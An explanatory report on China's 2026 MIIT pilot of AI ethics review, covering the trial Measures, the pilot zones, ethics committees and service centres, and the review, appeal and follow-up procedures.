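# China's 2026 pilot of AI ethics review: the rules, the procedure and the results

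## The pilot and the rules it puts into practice

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) ran a pilot of ethics review for artificial intelligence from 1 June to 30 November 2026. An ethics review examines a planned or running AI project for harm to people and society, and ends in approval, revision or refusal. The ministry's General Office published the plan on 9 May in a document known as the Notice. The pilot covered the provinces that host a national pilot zone for AI industrial innovation and application, a status MIIT gives to a city or district. Each province had to nominate one or two pilot cities, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), an account for European readers who follow Chinese standards.

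Concerns about two risks, algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, prompted the launch, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Algorithmic discrimination is when software treats some people worse than others without good reason, such as when a shopping platform quotes a higher price to a loyal customer. Emotional dependence is when a user relies on a chatbot for company or comfort in a way that harms them. A month earlier, MIIT's science and technology department (工业和信息化部科技司) had paired discrimination with deepfakes instead in its explanation of the rules, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026).

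The duty to review comes not from the pilot but from the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (the 2026 Measures), which ten state bodies issued in March 2026. The Measures apply across the country, including to firms outside the pilot cities. A reader could conclude otherwise from MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026), which described the pilot as a programme "requiring companies and research institutions to conduct ethics reviews". The pilot gave its cities help in setting up a review system and closer attention from the ministry, which wanted to know how the system ran. On 26 August, MIIT said at a government press conference that it was organising ethics review work in several cities, as 姜 (2026) reported for the *Beijing News* in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*.

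### What ethics review is

Ethics review is most familiar from medicine. Before a hospital enrols the first patient in a drug trial, a committee checks whether the patients will understand what they are agreeing to and whether the likely benefit justifies the risk, and it can send the plan back. China's general rules for all fields of research, the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review of 2023 (the 2023 Measures), also cover research on people, including research that uses their personal data, as well as research on laboratory animals. They extend to work that involves neither directly but may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, according to *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

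That last category is important for AI because the people a system may harm are often not research subjects. For example, a delivery rider whose working day depends on a dispatch algorithm never signed a consent form. The 2026 Measures therefore leave the consent form out of their list of application documents, although the 2023 list includes one. Applicants with AI projects describe the algorithm, the source of the data, the intended users and the risks. Reviewers check, among other things, whether the design guards against bias and whether users can step in and take control.

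A state authority grants a product licence for a particular product or activity, and a firm may not go ahead without it, whereas in ethics review the organisation's own ethics committee, or an outside service centre that reviews projects on commission, judges the project first. Ethics review also covers research and development, often before a product exists. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a translation with commentary, calls the procedure a "quasi-administrative approval process" and likens the continuing oversight to that of medicines. The comparison fits the paperwork, the deadlines and the checks after approval, but not who makes the decision. No drug regulator leaves the decision to a committee inside the manufacturer. Under the 2026 Measures, the committee or service centre makes the final decision even on high-risk projects, which must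 also go before a panel that the authorities convene.

Ethics review is also separate from content filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which registers algorithms and generative AI services. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, trace the filing duty to rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 and rules on synthetic media that followed in January 2023. Both sets of rules require filing for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. A control system for a chemical plant would hardly meet that test, but it could well need ethics review because a fault might kill someone.

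The two regimes overlap in Article 26 of the 2026 Measures, which lets a project skip the outside panel if it already faces registration, filing or licensing that includes an ethics check. In its explanation, MIIT presents this as relief for companies. No article of the 2026 Measures requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs writes that they must.

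### From the 2022 Opinions to the Notice

Statutes rank highest among Chinese rules, followed by the regulations of the State Council (the central government) and the formal rules of single ministries. "Normative documents" rank below these. They are a broad class of notices and measures through which ministries direct their own officials and the organisations they supervise. None of the ethics documents from 2022 to 2026 is a statute. The underlying statute is the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which both sets of Measures cite as a basis.

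**The 2022 Opinions.** In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The Opinions set the overall framework for ethics governance in every field of research. As a Party and government policy document, they carry great weight with officials, but they contain no review procedure that a company could follow.

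**The 2023 Measures.** The 2023 Measures set out the procedure for ethics review. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies adopted them on 7 September 2023 and published them a month later. They specify which organisations must have an ethics committee, how the committee decides and which kinds of project need a second examination. Organisations doing sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences must have a committee. The ministry's website lists the Measures as a normative document, which ranks below a ministerial rule.

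**The 2025 draft.** On 7 August 2025 MIIT posted a non-binding draft that covered only AI and asked the public for comments. It added rules on what applicants must disclose about data and algorithms and what reviewers should look for in a model, as well as a chapter on services such as training and risk-assessment tools. It also made concrete provisions for the service centres, which the 2023 Measures had only proposed to explore.

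**The 2026 Measures.** The final text bears the date of 20 March 2026 and took effect on issue, though the public saw it only in early April. The signatories, as the issuing notice in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists them, are:

- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency
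- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
- the National Health Commission
- the People's Bank of China
- the Cyberspace Administration of China
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Association for Science and Technology

*Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an industry and information technology expert, who called the text an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing ethics framework. That is about right, since the 2023 Measures still govern whatever the AI text leaves open, including details such as the size of a committee.

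The 2026 Measures impose duties, although Xinhua's English-language *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) used the word "guideline", which sounds more optional than the Chinese. The Measures are weak because of their legal rank. Ministries and other bodies issued them as a joint notice, which makes them a normative document, and China's Administrative Penalty Law does not let normative documents create penalties. Any fine has to come from a statute that the same conduct also breaches.

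**The Notice** of May 2026 ranks lowest. The General Office of one ministry issued it to give provincial authorities their tasks and dates for the six months. It affects companies through the measures their city then takes.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft, and *清风物语* (2026), the newsletter of the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院物理研究所), reprints the final text in Chinese, so readers can compare the two versions article by article.

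The title changed from "ethics management services" (管理服务) in the draft to "ethics review and services" (审查与服务) in the final text. "Review" is more specific than "management", which could mean almost any internal policy on ethics, because a review starts with an application and ends with a decision. The drafters carried the change through the body of the text. The draft would have made a company responsible for "ethics management services" on its premises, while the final text makes it responsible for managing ethics review. The role of government departments also changed, from running "management and service work" to supervising reviews.

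The number of signatories fell from eleven to ten. The Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the National Financial Regulatory Administration left the list, and the Ministry of Education joined it.

Several changes made the rules stricter. The draft called for ethics committees only in organisations "with the necessary prerequisites", which would have let a firm cite a lack of staff or money as a reason not to set one up. The final text drops this condition and refers to the test in the 2023 Measures, which depends on how sensitive the research is. The draft would also have let the authorities hire a service centre to carry out the second examination of a project it had already reviewed for a client. Article 11 now forbids a centre to do both for the same project.

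The final text also makes privacy a guiding principle and a separate review point, and it drops respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability from the principles. It increases the number of review points from five to six and moves human well-being from last to first. For penalties, the draft named only the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and referred generally to other laws. The final text also names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The draft's general reference already covered these three, so naming them mostly makes it clearer to companies which laws they could be penalized under.

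One change went the other way, and it may matter more than the rest. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, but the final text mentions only the risks of its expected application. That still covers emotional dependence, which arises when people use a chatbot as its makers intended. Deepfake fraud is less clearly covered. The developer of a voice-cloning tool can describe its expected application as dubbing films, and nothing in the list of application papers now requires the developer to discuss its use by impostors. A committee can still raise that risk, but it will have to think of it without prompting from the application.

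The list of high-risk projects that need a second examination came through unaltered, with the same three kinds of system.

### Pilot zones

A pilot zone (先导区) is an instrument of industrial policy. MIIT awards the status so that a place can try out policies early, open its factories and public services to new AI products, and bring those products into wide use. 安徽财经网's *合肥获批建设国家人工智能产业创新应用先导区* (2026) describes the aim as the fusion of AI with the "real economy", without mentioning safety. The zones were still practical places for MIIT to run an ethics pilot, because they had many AI developers and local officials already used to working with the ministry.

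A Xinhua report of February 2021 lists the first eight zones, and Global Times gave the provinces of those added that month. An official page from the People's Government of Hunan Province, *MIIT Approves Changsha to Establish National AI Innovation and Application Pilot Zone* (2022), covers the next three and confirms the total of eleven at that date. Three more approvals became public while the pilot was running. The first was for Yinchuan, which 李 (2026) reported as the first zone in the north-west in *国家人工智能产业创新应用先导区落地银川*. Hefei was next, and Chongqing followed in September, according to 华龙网's *再添“国字号”招牌！重庆获批建设国家人工智能产业创新应用先导区* (2026).

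| Pilot zone | Province or equivalent | Approval public by |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai (Pudong New Area) | Shanghai | February 2021 |
| Shenzhen | Guangdong | February 2021 |
| Jinan–Qingdao | Shandong | February 2021 |
| Beijing | Beijing | February 2021 |
| Tianjin (Binhai New Area) | Tianjin | February 2021 |
| Hangzhou | Zhejiang | February 2021 |
| Guangzhou | Guangdong | February 2021 |
| Chengdu | Sichuan | February 2021 |
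| Changsha | Hunan | October 2022 |
| Nanjing | Jiangsu | October 2022 |
| Wuhan | Hubei | October 2022 |
| Yinchuan | Ningxia | August 2026 |
| Hefei | Anhui | August 2026 |
| Chongqing | Chongqing | September 2026 |

By 15 October 2026 MIIT counted 18 zones, four more than these fourteen. *覆盖1000余个场景 工信部发布人工智能“产业导航图”* (朱 and 孙, 2026), written for the state broadcaster, reports this total but gives only Beijing and Jinan–Qingdao as examples. It is unclear which zones the other four are and when they were approved.

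Provinces had to put forward their cities by 20 May, so the approvals of Yinchuan, Hefei and Chongqing came too late for the first round. The eleven older zones are in ten provinces or equivalents, as Guangdong has two. At one or two cities per province or equivalent, the pilot would include between ten and twenty cities, and more if any of the four unidentified zones already existed in May.

The Ministry of Science and Technology runs a separate scheme with a similar name, the "national new generation AI innovation and development pilot zones". English translators use "pilot zone" for both schemes, but the Chinese word in this one is 试验区, "experimental zone". These zones host technology demonstrations, policy tests and "social experiments", and the ministry planned to have about 20 by 2023, according to CSET's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and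 Development Pilot Zone* (2023). Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021) reported that there were 17 by December 2021.

Many cities hold both titles, so the lists are easy to confuse. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020) shows that Hefei, Chongqing, Xi'an and Deqing (a county near Hangzhou) were already on the science ministry's list in March 2020. MIIT approved Hefei and Chongqing more than six years later. Only MIIT's title counted for the ethics pilot, so being on the science ministry's list did not put Hefei and Chongqing in the pilot from its first day.

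## Deciding whether a project needs review and who reviews it

### Which projects are covered

Under Article 2 of the 2026 Measures, a project needs ethics review if it involves AI research, technology development or a similar activity, takes place in mainland China, and may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The article also covers any other project that already needs an AI ethics review under a law, an administrative regulation or a national rule.

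The list of harms is broad and open-ended. In the Chinese text that 清风物语 reprints, it ends with the character 等, roughly "and so on", which Geopolitechs's translation omits here. The Measures define none of the five harms. The 2023 Measures define an ethical risk, but only as one that somebody identifies "from an ethical perspective", in CSET's translation, which gives a project leader little help. A chatbot that encourages lonely users to drop their friends clearly falls under health, but it is much harder to say whether the electricity for a large training run counts as an environmental risk, because the article sets no threshold for energy, computing power or number of users.

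The threshold is also low, since a project needs review if it "may" cause such risks. Article 19 offers a shorter procedure for projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, which implies that some of these projects need review too.

The organisation itself first decides whether a project is in scope. Under the 2023 Measures, the ethics committee writes a method for assessing risk and helps staff to use it. If the assessment shows that the project is in scope, the project leader must apply for review. Neither set of Measures requires anyone outside the organisation to confirm a decision that no review is needed, so a leader who wants to avoid the paperwork may be able to.

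The ethics review rules apply to work done in mainland China, regardless of who owns the company or where its users live. They cover a foreign company's laboratory in Shanghai but not a Chinese company's laboratory in Singapore, even if people in China later use the product. Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan are also excluded, because the Chinese term (境内) refers to the mainland, as CSET explains in a note to the draft. China's rules on generative AI reach further and let regulators cut off foreign companies that serve Chinese users from abroad and break Chinese law, according to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

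Article 2 has no test for projects split between countries, such as one in which a team in Beijing prepares the data and a team in California trains the model. The 2023 Measures do require international collaborations to also pass any ethics review prescribed by the partners' countries.

### Whether deployment counts

Summaries differ on whether the rules cover deployment, meaning the use of a finished system. The title of CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* mentions only research and development. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* adds "other science and technology activities". Mayer Brown's summary of the draft included "application". SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) first describes the scope as research and development, but concludes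 that the Measures build ethics review into "the lifecycle of AI development and deployment".

The wording favours the narrow version. Article 2 names scientific research and technology development, again followed by 等. Chinese drafters use this character both to leave a list open and to end a complete one, so it is weak evidence either way. A more useful guide is *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, a set of ethical norms that a national expert committee on AI governance published in 2021. It separates research and development from supply and use. It defines research and development as scientific research, technology development, product creation and the like. Supply means production, operation and sales, and use means buying, consuming and operating AI products. Article 2 repeats the first two items in the definition of research and development and includes nothing from the definitions of supply and use. The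 2021 norms do not control the meaning of the 2026 Measures, but they show that Chinese policy already had terms for deployment when the ministries drafted Article 2.

The re-review list, which names the high-risk projects that need a second examination, supports the same reading. Each of its three entries concerns the "research and development" (研发) of a system, and MIIT repeats this in its explanation.

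Some provisions suggest a wider scope, but they mostly show that reviewers of a development project must think ahead to its use. They do not make the decision to use a finished system a reason for review. Article 3 requires ethics to be part of the whole process of an AI activity, applicants must describe the expected users, and reviewers check for a plan to monitor the system continuously. The *Xinmin Evening News* (2025) concluded from similar provisions in the draft, in *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, that every stage, including continued operation, has to meet ethical norms.

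The dispute changes little for most developers. A company that keeps retraining its chatbot after release is still doing technology development. A hospital that adapts a purchased model to its own patient records probably is too, and research on personal data comes under the 2023 Measures anyway. The answer is less clear for an organisation that buys a finished system and runs it unchanged, such as an employer with software that ranks job applicants. On the most natural reading, the employer needs no review, but the open-ended 等 makes the wording inconclusive. MIIT could settle the question, because Article 36 lets it interpret the Measures together with other departments. Provinces could also address it in the detailed rules they may write under Article 34.

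### Who must have an ethics committee

Under Article 9, every university, research institute, hospital and company that works on AI is responsible for managing its own ethics reviews. Only those whose research is ethically "sensitive" must set up a committee, which is the same test as in 2023, and others may set one up if they need one. Geopolitechs leaves out the sensitivity condition when it writes that all organisations developing AI must establish committees.

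Neither set of Measures defines "sensitive". 顾, 尤, 郑 and colleagues (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, regretted this in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* when the 2023 Measures came out. They think the duty to set up a committee falls on companies that work in a sensitive field and have a considerable need for review, while other companies can decide for themselves and may commission reviews from outside. Article 12 of the 2026 Measures provides for organisations that have a project in scope but no committee, which counts against a stricter reading that all AI is a sensitive field and every developer needs a committee. Still, a company with a project on the re-review list would struggle to argue that its research is not sensitive.

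The duty is binding on organisations that meet the test. The Chinese text of the 2023 Measures uses 应 ("shall") for them and 可 ("may") for everyone else. Digital Watch translates 应 as "should", which is too weak.

The 2023 Measures do not list failing to set up a committee as a violation, though a catch-all for other breaches would cover it. The violations they list include starting a project without approval, forging an approval and going beyond what the committee approved. Any punishment needs a basis in statute, and 顾 and colleagues point to Article 112 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. It lets the authorities order an offender to correct the conduct. If the project had public funding or produced illegal gains, they can stop it and take the money back. In serious cases they can name the offender publicly and bar it from publicly funded research for a time. Article 112 covers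 research that endangers people or the public interest, or that breaches research ethics, so a company that has no committee but sends every project to a service centre would be an unlikely target. It would run a greater legal risk by skipping review.

### Members, conflicts of interest and resources

The rules on membership come mostly from the 2023 Measures. A committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. (SESEC gives the minimum as five, but that is the quorum for a review meeting.) The members must include technical experts, people with a background in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. Committees in ethnic minority areas also need members who know local conditions. For AI projects, Article 10 of the 2026 Measures requires experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. No rule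 sets a minimum share of outsiders, so a company can fill most of the seats with its own employees.

It can be hard to find seven people who are able to judge the project, and medicine has the same problem. 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, quotes Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, who finds that the ability of review committees varies widely between institutions. Liu wants committees to include experts in the technology under review or, failing that, to hire independent consultants. The 2026 Measures allow such consultants if they have no direct interest in the project and do not vote. An AI company's committee is more likely to lack expertise in ethics or law than in engineering.

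Members must also give independent opinions, keep technical secrets and personal data confidential, attend training and step aside if they have a conflict of interest. The 2023 Measures do not define a conflict of interest and leave each committee to write its own procedures for handling one. Working for the applicant cannot count as a conflict, or no company could review its own projects. A sensible rule would exclude at least the project team and its managers. It is less clear whether a member who owns shares in the company should vote on its main product.

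The organisation must give the committee staff, an office and money, and must take "effective measures" to protect its independence. The Measures give no further detail on these requirements, so the committee depends on a budget from the management whose projects it can stop. The committee also trains researchers and advises them on their risk assessments. The *Xinmin Evening News* welcomed this as a way to bring ethics into an organisation's daily work. That is a real benefit, but members may later have to judge an assessment they helped to write.

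Within 30 days of setting up a committee, the organisation must enter its members, charter and working rules on a national registration platform. A report on the committee's work is due by 31 March each year. Certification is voluntary. 顾 and colleagues expected it to help determine whether a committee is fit to do the job. According to SESEC, the pilot cities were to test certification of AI ethics management systems.

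### The service centre

An organisation goes to a service centre if it has no committee or its committee is not capable of doing the review. People without an employer, such as independent developers, must use a centre. They first gained access to outside review under the 2023 Measures, as 周, 孙 and 周 (2024) note in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*.

Under Article 12, a company with a capable committee must apply to that committee rather than to a centre, which makes it harder to shop around for a more lenient reviewer. But the article treats companies that do not need a committee the same as those that neglected to set up a required one. A company that breached this duty can apparently still get a valid approval from a centre.

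The 2023 Measures required organisations without a suitable committee to commission another organisation's committee in writing. For such organisations, the 2026 Measures mention only service centres. It is unclear whether an AI start-up may still ask a nearby university's committee to review its project, which could matter a great deal in a province that has no centre yet.

Only a ministry or the provincial department in charge of AI ethics can establish a service centre, which is based at an existing organisation. The centre must have written procedures and full-time staff who can carry out reviews, and the authorities supervise it. It can offer reviews, re-reviews, training and advice. The Measures set no fees and do not specify who pays.

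The rules on how a centre reaches its decisions are looser than those for committees. A centre "may" follow the committee rules when it organises a review, so the Measures do not firmly require it to assign any particular number of reviewers to a case. However, a centre's reviewers do not normally work for the applicant, which makes them more independent than an in-house committee.

The ban on both reviewing and re-reviewing the same project keeps a centre from judging whether its own decision followed the rules and was reasonable. But a centre can still review one product for a company and re-review the company's next one. It can also advise a company on an application and then review that application, which creates much the same problem the ban is meant to prevent.

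### Choosing between the two

Organisations that have a choice face the following trade-offs.

| | Own committee | Service centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff, office and training, even in a quiet year; each extra review is cheap | No standing cost; possible fee for each review |
| Confidentiality | Details stay mostly in-house, though outside members see them | An outside body sees the whole application |
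| Knowledge | Knows the product well; may lack ethicists or lawyers | Sees many kinds of project; may know less about this one |
| Independence | Management provides the budget and may employ most members | No stake in the product; may depend on fees |

**A large laboratory** should have its own committee, and in most cases it probably must. It runs many projects and changes them often, and project leaders must report every change in ethical risk to the reviewers. Sending each report to an outside body would be slow and would expose details of unreleased models. The laboratory's own engineers may also be the only people who understand how a new system behaves. However, an internal committee may find it hard to be independent, because it may have to delay a release that the company's income depends on. Appointing more outside members than the rules require could reduce this problem. The laboratory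 could also pay a centre to train the committee while keeping the decisions in-house.

**A university** can staff a committee more cheaply than most companies because it already employs engineers, lawyers and philosophers. Secrecy is less of a concern if it plans to publish the results. Many universities also have a committee for medical research, and the Measures don't forbid adding AI experts to it. That could save work on a project such as a diagnostic tool, which may come under the health ministry's ethics rules as well as the general and AI-specific Measures. 顾 and colleagues expected the medical rules and the 2023 Measures to apply side by side, and thought the health authorities' special requirements might take priority. The drawback is that professors will review the projects of colleagues who may later review theirs. A centre makes more sense for a small college with one or two AI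 projects a year.

A ten-person start-up can hardly run its own committee. Even with one outside member, six employees would have to sit on it, and most of them would be reviewing their own work. The start-up could add more outsiders, but it would have to find them and probably pay them, so a service centre is the realistic option. However, the Measures do not exempt small firms. A start-up that builds an AI companion for people with depression, for example, may still be required to set up a committee, even if it lacks the means.

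The start-up's main reason to hesitate is confidentiality, because its algorithm may be the only valuable thing it owns. The 2023 Measures require committee members to keep information confidential, but the 2026 Measures have no equivalent rule specifically for service centre staff. The start-up would do well to include a confidentiality clause in its contract with the centre.

Article 5 promises small and medium-sized firms more support. The draft referred to support with AI ethics in general, while the final text specifically promises "support and service" for ethics review. MIIT's explanation says the aim is to lower companies' compliance costs. Neither document mentions a subsidy, a fee waiver or a budget. The pilot partly put the promise into practice by directing organisations without a committee to local centres, as SESEC reports. But the Notice offered funding preferences to regions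 that did well in the pilot, so a start-up would benefit only if its local government passed the money on.

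## The review procedure, from application to follow-up

A project goes through the same steps whether a committee or a service centre reviews it. MIIT's explanation lists them as application, acceptance, review, decision, appeal and follow-up. An outside panel also reviews projects on the re-review list before the final decision. Deadlines run in calendar days unless the text specifies working days. The rules on voting and record keeping come mostly from the 2023 Measures.

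### Application

The project leader files the application, which under Article 12 must include a project plan, a risk assessment with plans for controlling the risks, and a signed commitment. The article does not state the purpose of each document, but most of them contain evidence on something the reviewers have to check.

| What the applicant hands in | What reviewers can use it for |
|---|---|
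| Background, aims and plan of the research | Weighing the project's value against its risks; checking later that the work stayed within the plan |
| Legal credentials of the organisations and details of the staff | Confirming that the people involved are qualified and allowed to do the work |
| Sources of funding | Seeing who has an interest in the result |
| The algorithm and how it works | Understanding how the system reaches its results and whether anyone can explain them |
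| Sources of the data and how the team obtains it | Checking for privacy problems and bias |
| Methods of testing and evaluation | Judging whether the tests would find faults before users do |
| Planned software or hardware, fields of use and intended users | Working out who could be harmed and whether the project is on the re-review list |
| Assessment of the ethical risks of the expected use | Comparing the leader's view of the risks with their own |
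| Plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies | Checking that someone would notice harm and could stop it |
| Signed commitment to research ethics and integrity | Holding the leader to what the application promises |

The draft also called for applicants to explain how they would clean the data. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* (2026) includes this in its summary, but the final rules omit it. Cleaning can introduce bias. For example, a team that deletes incomplete employment records before training a hiring tool may mostly delete the records of people who took time off to raise children. Reviewers still have to check how the team selected its training data, so they would do well to ask about cleaning too.

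They are free to do so, because Article 12 only lists what the papers "mainly" include. The 2023 list has two other useful items that the AI list leaves out: declarations of conflicts of interest and information on earlier ethics reviews of the project, including whether another committee has already turned it down.

Approval has to come before the work begins, because starting without it is a violation, but no article sets a date by which the leader must apply. The 2026 Measures have no transition period for projects already under way. Many of those projects should already have had a review, as the 2023 Measures had applied since 1 December 2023.

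Article 18 lets organisations working on a joint project recognise each other's review results. A small partner can then avoid repeating a review that a large university has already done. Recognition is optional, so any partner can still insist on its own review.

### Acceptance and the choice of procedure

The committee or service centre first decides whether to accept the application. If papers are missing, it must tell the applicant about all of them at the same time. If it accepts the application, it chooses the general, simplified or emergency procedure, based on how likely and how serious the risks are and how urgent the project is.

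| | General | Simplified | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Whenever the other two do not | Risks no greater than those of daily life; small changes to an approved plan; follow-up of a project without major changes | Public emergencies and similar situations |
| Who reviews | A meeting of at least five committee members | At least two members, whom the chair picks | Set by the committee's own emergency rules |
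| Votes needed | Two-thirds of the members present | Agreement among the reviewers | No specific rule |
| Deadline | 30 days from acceptance | 30 days from acceptance | Generally 72 hours, or 36 hours for the first review of a project on the re-review list |

The Measures set no deadline for accepting an application, and the 30-day limit starts only on acceptance, so a slow committee can leave an application unopened for weeks without breaking any time limit. The Measures also give no grounds for refusing to accept an application. The right of appeal covers decisions that follow a review, so an applicant whose application was never accepted apparently cannot appeal.

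### The general procedure

The committee's chair, or a deputy the chair names, runs the meeting. The reviewers can call in the applicant to explain the plan, and they can meet by video if the committee's rules allow it. Their questions cover six areas, including human well-being and privacy.

The two-thirds rule comes from the 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, and applies to every review decision, including a refusal. At a meeting of five, a decision needs four votes. If three members want to approve a project and two want to refuse it, neither side has enough votes, and neither set of Measures covers this case. In practice the members would probably agree to send the project back for revision.

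The 2026 Measures may allow a committee to meet without anyone from outside the organisation. Under the 2023 Measures, a meeting must include members from the different categories that make up a committee, including people from outside the organisation. The 2026 Measures instead refer to the categories in their own Article 10, which are all fields of expertise. A company could therefore argue that five of its own employees with the right backgrounds are enough for a valid meeting. But Article 10 also requires the committee's composition to follow the 2023 rules, so a stricter reading is possible. Under either reading, a committee that wants its approvals to be credible should have an outsider attend.

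These meeting rules are optional for a service centre. The draft would have let a centre form an expert group for each review, as CSET's translation shows, but the final text dropped this provision too. An applicant should therefore ask the centre in advance how many people will review the project and how they will vote.

The reviewers can extend the 30-day deadline if the case is complex or if the applicant needs to add or correct documents. They must state the new deadline, but the Measures don't limit the length of the extension.

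### The simplified procedure

The simplified procedure is meant for projects that don't need a full committee's attention. Software that sorts a company's own technical manuals might qualify, because an error would do little more than make a manual hard to find. The 2023 Measures also allow the procedure for projects with risks equivalent to those of a health check-up. The 2026 Measures leave out this comparison, which suits medical research better than software.

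The second use is for small changes to an approved plan. The 2023 Measures allow the shortcut only if the change does not affect the balance of risks and benefits. The AI text requires only that the risks do not grow relative to the benefits, so a team can also use the shortcut for a small change that makes its system safer.

The two reviewers can approve a project but cannot refuse one. If they reach a negative opinion, have doubts about the content or disagree with each other, the project moves to the general procedure. This is a sensible safeguard for applicants, but it protects the public less well, since the chair picks both reviewers and could pick two who rarely object.

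The 2023 Measures require the decision to give reasons for using the simplified procedure. These reasons matter because the choice depends on a risk estimate that reviewers make before they have studied the project in full. If the software later harms someone, the written reasons will show whether the estimate was careless.

### The emergency procedure

Each committee and service centre must write its own emergency rules in advance. The Measures give public emergencies as the example of when to use these rules, which would cover a model that predicts the spread of a new virus or one that plans evacuation routes during a flood. Commercial pressure, such as a rival's product launch, would be unlikely to count. The 2023 Measures also forbid anyone to use an emergency to justify skipping a review or lowering its standards.

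The 72-hour limit is in both the draft and the final text in 清风物语. Both qualify it with "generally", so it is not absolute, and neither specifies whether the hours run from submission or acceptance.

In an emergency, the committee or centre should finish its first review of a project on the re-review list within 36 hours. The 2026 Measures set no separate emergency deadline for the expert panel. Under the 2023 Measures, the 72 hours include the panel's work, so the panel and the final decision would probably have to share the remaining 36.

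An emergency review leaves less time to find people with the right expertise. The 2023 Measures require such a review to include reviewers from the relevant field, or outside consultants if the committee has no such reviewers. The 2026 Measures merely allow reviewers to invite consultants when necessary. The stricter 2023 rule fills a gap in the newer text without contradicting it, so a careful committee should follow the 2023 rule and keep a list of experts who have agreed to be on call.

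### Decision and appeal

A review has three main outcomes:

- **Approval.** The team may start work within the limits of the approved plan.
- **Revision and new review.** The reviewers suggest changes, and the team must come back with a new version before it can start.
- **Refusal.** The reviewers must give their reasons.

Geopolitechs mistranslates the second outcome as "approval after modification". The Chinese (修改后再审) means that the reviewers examine the project again after the changes. A team that relied on the translation could make the changes and start work without approval.

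The 2023 Measures list four possible outcomes, including approval with modifications. Article 16 of the 2026 Measures and MIIT's explanation both leave that outcome out, but their lists end with 等 ("etc."), so a committee might still try to approve a project on condition that the team makes a small correction. It would be safer to ask for the correction and then approve the new version under the simplified procedure, if the risks are low enough.

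The Measures do not set a deadline for resubmitting a project, limit the number of rounds, or say how long the second review may take. Presumably, a new 30-day period begins when the reviewers accept the revised papers.

An applicant who disagrees with a decision has only three working days from receiving it to appeal. An applicant who receives a refusal on a Friday afternoon has until Wednesday to read the reasons, talk to colleagues and write a reply. The 2023 Measures set no deadline for appeals, but require them to be in writing, with reasons and supporting documents. If the grounds are good enough, the reviewers must make a new decision within seven working days.

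An applicant appeals to the same committee or service centre that made the decision, which also judges whether the grounds are good enough. If it thinks they are not, it can leave its decision in place, and no rule requires it to explain why. Neither set of Measures requires different members to hear the appeal or offers a further appeal to the authorities. The appeal can correct a simple error, such as a reviewer misreading where the data came from, but it is unlikely to help an applicant whose reviewers understood the project and disliked it.

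In a company, a disappointed project leader may have more success complaining to a senior manager. The 2023 Measures list interfering with a review as a violation, but it would be hard to prove that a manager who asked the committee to "take another look" had interfered.

Only the applicant can appeal, so nobody can appeal against an approval. A warehouse worker who thinks that new scheduling software treats older staff unfairly can complain to the company or the authorities, but cannot make the committee vote again.

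### Follow-up and changes to the project

Reviewers generally follow up on approved projects at least every 12 months, or at least every six months for projects on the re-review list. They can ask the project leader for documents and, if necessary, suspend or end the project.

Under the 2023 Measures, a follow-up review covers how the team has carried out and adjusted the plan, whether it has put the risk controls in place, and whether the risks may have changed. If nothing major has changed, two members can do the follow-up under the simplified procedure. The text does not exclude projects on the re-review list from this procedure, which is surprising because their shorter follow-up interval is supposed to mean closer attention.

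The leader must promptly report any change in the project's ethical risks, without waiting for the next follow-up. The 2023 Measures name two sources of such changes: adjustments to the plan and changes in the outside world. A team might adjust its plan by adding medical records to the training data or offering children a tool designed for adults. An outside change could be pupils starting to use a homework program as a substitute for friends, even though the developers have not changed the code.

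After a report, the reviewers weigh the risks and benefits again, recommend continuing or suspending the project, and hold a new ethics review "when necessary". For a project on the re-review list, a major change in risk always requires a new review and a new examination by the expert panel. Neither set of Measures defines "major" or gives a technical threshold, such as a certain amount of new data or gain in a model's abilities.

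This vagueness is a particular problem for AI. A drug trial follows a fixed protocol, so any departure is easy to see, but a chatbot team may change its model every week, and small updates can add up to a very different product. Each committee should therefore list the changes that its teams have to report. A reasonable list would include a new base model, a new kind of personal data, a new group of users and any new ability to act without a person's consent. Teams have a good reason to report early, because going beyond the approved scope is itself a violation.

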